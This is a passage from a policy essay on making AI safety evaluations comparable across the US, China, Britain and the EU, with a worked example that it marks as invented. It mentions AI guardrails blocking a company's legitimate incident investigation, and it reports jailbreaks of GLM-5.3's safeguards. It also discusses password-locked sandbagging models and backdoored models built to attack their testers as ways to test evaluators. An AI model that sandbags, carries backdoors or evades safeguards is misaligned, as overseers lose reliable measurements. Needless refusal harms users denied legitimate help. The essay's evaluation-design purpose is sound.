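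Developers and security firms do their own testing before release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks of safety testing and gave selected partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security companies, and that the model found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. This total is impressive evidence of ability, but there is no reference to compare it with, because it depends on which projects the partners chose and how long they let the model search.

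Z.ai also announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's best model on CyberGym, another test of finding software flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. The company ran each of the 1,507 tasks once. Chance variation between runs could give each score a standard uncertainty of up to 0.9 points, so the 0.7-point lead is no evidence that either model is better.

State standards in China have concentrated on what chatbots say to the public. A February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The committee's September 2025 governance framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control but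 sets no comparable pass marks for them. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If those standards include tests of dangerous abilities, any comparison with American results will depend heavily on how the standards are worded.

Some existing standards conflict outright, so the same sentence about Taiwan could make a chatbot's answer pass China's test and fail the American one. The first category of risk in the 2024 document is content that violates "core socialist values". CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated what it considered inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

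### Biology is harder to compare than hacking

The United States and China both publish results on biological risks, but they measure different things. The Shanghai laboratory measured how much models know and how well they handle laboratory problems. CAISI's published biology test of GLM-5.2 measures how often the model answers sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gives, but does not check whether the detail is right. A model that invents a convincing but useless recipe would therefore look dangerous on CAISI's test but harmless on a test of knowledge.

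CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models and fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI keeps the questions private because a list of good questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one, so a Chinese biologist can't judge whether they are dangerous or could have come from an ordinary textbook.

Uplift studies would provide the most relevant evidence. NIST says the American centre has published a draft guide to them and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

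### Britain as a tester of American models

The UK AI Security Institute tests both American and Chinese models, often on the same tasks. British law gives it no right to demand a model, so it depends on agreements with the American companies. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Claude Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's simulated network attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

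In July 2026 UK AISI used 70 hacking tasks to compare open models with closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a model released four months earlier. CAISI reached the same conclusion with other benchmarks. The two agencies' percentages have no common reference, but both agencies had tested Opus 4.6, so they could at least compare their rankings.

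The two institutes' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected institutes would be, because they share methods and software and published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 that same month. The ranking also depended on the type of test. On a 32-step test on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The British institute thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods to them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index.

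The joint evaluation used the same network. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they published before Moonshot was due to release its parameters. A Chinese laboratory could now download Kimi K3, but it would need the British network to repeat the more realistic test.

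### What the European Commission can demand

Of the three, only the EU has a general legal power to examine both American and Chinese models, as long as the developer offers them on the European market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents and test results. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can demand access to the model through the developer's interface, or to the source code.

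The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make it more like an inspector who checks petrol pumps than a national metrology institute. But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Commission would struggle to examine a Chinese model that is not for sale in Europe.

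The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice of July 2025, which covers much the same problems as the Network's guide but is backed by a regulator. Evaluations under the Code should have internal validity, meaning that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test; external validity, meaning that the result is evidence of how the model behaves outside the test; and reproducibility, meaning that others would get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

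Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 might have been reproducible, since anyone who copied the faulty settings could have got 3.8% again, but it had no internal validity.

Under the Code, evaluators must also try about as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a model's abilities, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they cannot find anyone qualified. Most of the evidence goes to the Commission's AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, so a foreign government that wanted to repeat a test would have to ask for the details.

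Signing the Code is voluntary. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no Chinese developer. Companies that didn't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the law, so the Commission may receive evaluations in several formats.

### What blocks a comparison

Unequal access to models probably matters most. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under Chinese majority ownership in 2025. A Chinese laboratory that got around these restrictions could still test only the public versions, with their safeguards on. American officials can test the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as often as they like. The Chinese government therefore has to take American scores for American models largely on trust, and it has little reason to accept a report that those models are safe.

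Accusations of distillation, which is training one model on the answers of a stronger one, make developers less willing to open their models. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation on an industrial scale. Z.ai did not respond to an earlier accusation about GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). An evaluator sends a model thousands of difficult questions and stores the answers. A distiller would begin the same way, so a company might be unable to tell the two apart from its logs alone.

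American export controls have also restricted Chinese access to advanced AI processors. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300, which are among the company's best. Another laboratory can run the same model on different chips, perhaps more slowly, so the controls don't prevent a comparison of open models, but they raise the cost of the long agent tests that matter most.

The evaluators also have national duties that a metrology institute doesn't. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing "adversary" systems and helping "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the centre's tasks. (SI here means superintelligence, not the International System of Units.) NIST also helps maintain the kilogram, an international unit that belongs to no country. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether the centre's test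 protocols were measurement standards or a means of competition.

Companies are no more neutral. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the Chinese model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The finding may well be correct, and others can test the part about GLM-5.3, but Anthropic sells a competing model. Such a test also doesn't account for legitimate work that safeguards block. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models' guardrails blocked its requests for help.

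Third countries that might host joint tests are under pressure too. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the White House was drafting plans to make countries pick a side and stay out of Beijing's AI framework. If the White House carried out these plans, a country like Singapore or Kenya could lose access to American technology for hosting a test with Chinese participants.

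US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement set up an exchange of test results or gave either country's laboratories a role in checking the other's models.

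## How a comparison of AI evaluators across rival states could work

Ideas for making AI evaluations comparable between countries come mostly from researchers. Their proposals range from creating a new scientific profession to setting up an international agency with inspectors.

### Proposals for better measurement

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls for a separate profession of "model metrologists". The researchers who build language models also build most of the tests, as astronomers once made their own telescopes. A fashionable benchmark that soon stops being useful can bring its makers as much attention as a careful one that takes far more work.

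Model metrologists would test a model for a particular job. General benchmarks could hardly have predicted that an Air Canada chatbot would offer a customer a discount the airline didn't give, a mistake for which a Canadian court made the airline pay. A metrologist could have taken the airline's rules, had a second model play difficult customers, and used software to check whether the chatbot broke a rule. Every test would use new conversations, so developers could not train on them.

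The method works when someone can write down what the model should do. An airline knows its own discount policy, but a government worried about weapons doesn't know what a future attacker will ask for. Freshly generated tests also make two laboratories' scores harder to compare.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities that came out of a conference in April 2025. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to a short passage on metrology, current tests generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, so regulators need large safety margins. Suppose a regulator wants to stop every model whose true score is above 60%. If its measurements may be off by 15 points, it has to stop every model that scores above 45%, including many harmless ones. If they may be off by 3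 points, it can set the threshold at 57%. Chinese and American specialists evidently agree on what is wrong with the tests, but they contributed as individuals, and the list doesn't settle who would run or pay for a comparison.

National metrology institutes are an obvious candidate. Duncan, writing from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, argues in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* that such institutes sell no AI products, know how to handle traceability and uncertainty, and already work together through the BIPM. So far, though, they have mostly used AI to measure other things. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes the British laboratory's work on a thermometer that drifts in extreme heat. The thermometer contains a metal with a known melting point, and a learning algorithm detects when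 the metal melts so that the device can be recalibrated. The same staff could probably improve the uncertainty budget of a hacking test, but they would need help from people who know how to hack. The independence Duncan has in mind is from companies, whereas a rival government would ask whether the institute is independent of its own state.

### Proposals for rules and inspectors

Reuel and colleagues, who found that most published results lack basic settings, have also built a tool that gathers the public information about each result into an "Evaluation Card" and shows what is missing. A reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH can check which subset and scoring rule produced the figure, and who reported it. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had tested, the developers' reports included none of the basic settings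 and the outsiders' reports included 17% of them.

The software gathers information that is already published, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. But a complete card can still contain a false score, and even completeness is partly a matter of opinion. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), two analysts separately compared most of the evaluations with STREAM, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. They then settled their differences with a third analyst, in a few cases by majority vote.

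Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed that the EU appoint a group of independent researchers to update evaluation standards, perhaps once a year. The group would also approve outside evaluators and audit their results. Three of the proposal's four aims (internal validity, external validity and reproducibility) now appear in the EU's Code of Practice. The fourth is portability, meaning that another laboratory can run a test on its own machines without rebuilding it. Any international comparison would depend on portability. Standards backed by EU law could influence companies elsewhere, but Paskov and colleagues warn that standards may create a false sense of security and that bureaucracy may keep the group from moving as fast as the technology.

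Other proposals would put pressure on whole countries. LawAI's *International Governance of Civilian AI* describes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares this with existing international oversight of aviation and shipping. The threat of import bans would give states a commercial reason to supervise their own companies, without foreign inspectors in every laboratory. Enforcement looks difficult, since customs officers can't tell by inspecting goods which AI models were used in making them. The proposal also covers only civilian AI.

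The best-known idea is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, both supported the idea in 2023. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for possible use on AI. Drawing on the history of arms inspections, AMC (2026) reports that international bodies have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. For AI, it suggests continuous monitoring of computing power, with site visits as a backup.

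AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the nuclear model because AI is a general-purpose technology. AMC sees the same difficulty, since the computers that train a medical model can also train a dangerous one. Trusted findings may also fail to prevent a conflict. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, supports an IAEA-style agency for AI but observed in June 2025 that Iran was being bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country. The agency would still need laboratories whose test results both sides accept, because a count of processors doesn't show what a model can do.

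### An illustration with four laboratories

Laboratories could start comparing their work before any of these institutions exists. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that rivals can work together more safely on protocols and ways of verifying claims than on evaluations themselves. A first comparison should therefore use a model that everyone already has and tasks that would be harmless if they leaked.

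The following example and its scores are invented. Laboratories K and L belong to one alliance, and M and N belong to its rival. All four test the same open-weight model on biology tasks. In each task, the model reads the records of a harmless experiment, such as an attempt to grow baker's yeast, and has to find the mistake that ruined it. The task writers planted the mistake, so they know the answer.

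Each laboratory writes 100 tasks, and a public draw assigns half of each set to the final test and half to practice. The organisers publish each laboratory's score on its own tasks separately, because the laboratory knew those answers in advance.

All four laboratories also run the model themselves, on machines they control. In the Network's joint exercises, the leading institutes ran the models, while Kenya's institute wrote tasks and annotated data but has no documented run of its own. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test but depended on others for computers, money or model access had at most partial independence. A rival in that position could criticise the others' results without being able to check them.

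The model travels as a file, and each laboratory first calculates the file's cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint like the one in the OIML's guidance on software. Matching hashes prove that the laboratories have the same file. A good hash also protects against fraud, because nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A laboratory might still run the model with rounded parameters, so the laboratories also give it 50 agreed sentences and compare the probabilities it assigns to the next word. Different processors cause small differences, but a large difference means that somebody has set up the model differently.

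Next, the laboratories register their protocols before they see the final tasks. The rules fix the computing budget and the grading but let each laboratory choose its own prompts and agent software. The measurand is the model's average success rate over all the protocols that the rules allow. Under this definition, a prompt can raise or lower a score relative to that average, and it makes sense to average the laboratories' results.

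Each laboratory tries four protocols, with five attempts per task under each. K gets 56, 57, 63 and 64%, so its result is 60%. The four scores have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the standard uncertainty of their mean is

$$u = \frac{4.1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 2.0 \ \text{points}$$

The 2.0-point figure includes the effect of protocol choice. If it included only chance variation between attempts, it would be at most 0.8 points. Even 2.0 may be too low, because one team wrote all four protocols and may have made the same questionable choice in each.

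To keep the results secret until everyone has finished, each laboratory puts its result in a file with a long random number and publishes the file's hash. Once all four hashes are public, the laboratories publish the files. A laboratory can't change its result after publishing the hash, and the random number stops the others from finding the score by trying every possible percentage. The laboratory that coordinates the comparison follows the same procedure, so the rivals don't have to find a third party they both trust. If a laboratory refuses to publish its file after seeing the other results, the organisers make the refusal public.

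The table gives the results in percent, with a reference value calculated as a weighted mean, as for gauge blocks.

| Laboratory | Score | Standard uncertainty | Deviation from 56 (all four included) | Deviation from 60 (N left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 60 | 2 | +4 ± 3.3 | 0 ± 3.0 |
| L | 64 | 4 | +8 ± 7.7 | +4 ± 7.5 |
| M | 59 | 2 | +3 ± 3.3 | −1 ± 3.0 |
| N | 47 | 2 | −9 ± 3.3 | −13 ± 4.8 |

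As in the gauge block example, the other three laboratories agree once the outlier, N, is left out. M is N's ally, but its result agrees with those of K and L, so this doesn't look like a dispute between the alliances. If M had also reported 47%, the laboratories would have split two against two, and no formula could have shown which pair was right. Adding laboratories from other countries would make such a tie less likely.

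Rivals might prefer the median as a reference value, because a single laboratory can't move it far. Here the median is 59.5%, and it would be the same for any result from N below 59%. However, it doesn't account for the results from K and M being more certain than the result from L.

To find the cause, K and N exchange code. If K also gets about 47% with N's code, the fault is in the code; if K gets 60%, it is in N's machines or in what N reported. Suppose K gets 47%, and the transcripts show that N's software cut off the end of long experimental records, where the mistake often was. N can fix that within a day, and nobody has to decide whether N did it on purpose, but N's original score stays in the published report.

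A second round would measure how good the laboratories are at elicitation. Each would have a month to get the highest score it could from the model by any method, including further training. Nobody would average these results, because each is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If laboratory K reached 81%, M 78% and N 62%, governments should be wary of a low score that N reports for any other model.

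### Blind tests of the evaluators

N's staff knew that others would check their work on the yeast tasks. An organiser can test how they perform when they don't know the answer by hiding a known ability in a model, as the OPCW hides known chemicals in its samples. The organiser might train an open model on facts about an invented bacterium until it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, or train a model to give wrong answers unless the prompt contains a password. In the experiments with deliberately underperforming models, further training generally restored the hidden ability, so a good laboratory with access to the parameters should find most hidden abilities.

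The organiser can also damage a model, for example by making it always confuse millilitres with microlitres. A laboratory that still reports the undamaged model's score is grading too leniently or copying published results.

Some of the models must be controls with no hidden ability, or a laboratory could get a perfect score by flagging every model. If five of the ten models have a hidden ability, a laboratory that tossed a coin for each would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. Anyone can check whether an open model's parameters differ from the public original, so the organiser should give the controls a little harmless training to change their parameters too.

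Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work gives rivals a chance to plant backdoors. One example would be a model trained to attack the computer that tests it. The laboratories should run the test models on isolated machines, and each alliance could prepare half of the models. Before the test, the organisers would publish a hash of each model's description, and they would reveal the description if a government later called a result a fabrication.

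The staff would still know that a test was under way. To avoid this, an AI company could include an altered model among those it normally sends to its national institute, with only a few officials aware of it.

### What harmless tasks leave out

Success on the yeast tasks shows that a laboratory can run a biology evaluation, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a model is dangerous. A developer may have removed papers on deadly viruses from the training data, so a model that is excellent with yeast may know little about those viruses. Some steps in making a weapon may also have no harmless equivalent. Harmless substitutes work better for testing hacking, because breaking into a program written for the test takes much the same skill as breaking into a real one.

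Each government could check the connection in private by running a dozen open models on the yeast tasks and on its own secret questions about pathogens, then publishing only how closely the two rankings agree. If both found close agreement despite using different secret questions, the yeast scores would be a reasonable substitute for pathogen scores in a first look at a new model. If they found little, the comparison would still show which laboratories are competent, but governments should not use the yeast scores to decide whether a model is safe to release.

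### What a laboratory may disclose

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues for openness with exceptions. Evaluators should at least publish the purpose of a test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. They should withhold questions that contain dangerous information, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and enough of the test questions that developers can't train on them all. Instead of publishing a dangerous question set, they can explain how they made and validated it and give invented examples.

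ISED also wants a range with nearly every score. The range in its example reflects only uncertainty from the choice of questions, so the four laboratories in the illustration would have to report the effect of their protocols separately.

How much an evaluator reveals depends on the audience. The public gets the least, trusted bodies such as governments get more, and the developer may need a full account of its model's weaknesses. ISED suggests that evaluators could send jailbreak methods securely to members of the Network. A Chinese laboratory in a comparison would be neither an ordinary member of the public nor a trusted partner.

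Rival states would need a separate category of access. They could receive the harmless tasks, the code and the transcripts, but only a hash of each government's secret questions. If a government later released an old set of questions, the others could check it against the hash to confirm that the government had not changed the questions since sharing it.

### From open models to closed ones

Suppose K now reports that its country's newest closed model can't help a novice make a weapon. M knows from the comparisons that K is competent. But M can't download the model and repeat the test, so it has to ask what access K had, which model K tested, and whether the developer has changed the model since.

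A low score means little if the evaluator had only an ordinary customer's access. Paskov and colleagues want evaluators to be able to test versions without safeguards and train the model further. To protect trade secrets, evaluators could do this in a secure room at the company or through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters. Song and colleagues would like such tests to be "double-blind", so that the evaluator can't see the parameters and the developer can't see the questions. A rival state's evaluator could in principle work under those conditions too, but political distrust will probably keep it out for some time. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, recommend that governments start with bilateral agreements to oversee AI laboratories while they lay the groundwork for a multilateral body.

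K can publish the hash of the model it tested, but M has no file to compare it with. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on "verifiable audits", which would let others check the accuracy of reported results. Until such methods are ready, observers from both sides could watch technicians load the file onto an isolated computer, calculate its hash and run the tests. The observers would see the hash and the scores but not the parameters.

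Even then, the company might offer its customers a different model. Inspectors could send the same prompts to the sealed copy and to the public service at random times, and compare the answers. If the company secretly used another model for 5% of requests, and each check could tell the two apart, the chance of missing it after 59 checks would be

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$$

This works only if the model is offered through a public service. M would have no way to learn that a state kept a stronger model for its own military.

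Every update to the parameters produces a new hash, so K's verdict does not cover the updated model. Repeating the whole evaluation each time would be expensive, so K could first run a short set of tests and continue to the full set only if the scores had changed by more than their uncertainty. The short set should always test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because even a small update can remove its refusals. New tools or a larger reasoning budget can make a model more capable without changing the hash, so the certificate should name these settings. It should also expire after a few months even if nothing has changed, because elicitation methods improve.

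### Whether shared tests help a rival

Elicitation methods are probably the most sensitive thing to share. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This improved performance on many tasks, and developers now include it in the standing instructions of some models. If K explained how it reached 81%, M's country could use the method to improve its own models. A good test of dangerous ability could also help a weapons programme by showing its engineers whether they were making progress.

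K could reduce the first risk by handing over only the model's answers for the others to grade. That is weaker evidence, because a biologist on K's staff could have written the answers. Observers and a short time limit would make such cheating harder, but the observers might learn something about the method.

Even allies don't share everything. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the rest of the Network, withhold others and decide the remainder case by case. For rivals, Song and colleagues distinguish between findings and methods. A country that discovers a new model could help criminals everywhere has good reason to warn its rivals, but it may not want to explain how it got the model to show that ability.

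States much more hostile to each other have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The yeast tasks and the procedure for sealing results are similarly harmless to share, so the first round of the comparison would carry little risk. Sharing a method for getting a model to plan work with dangerous pathogens would be riskier, and a government that has such a method should probably tell its rivals only that the danger exists.
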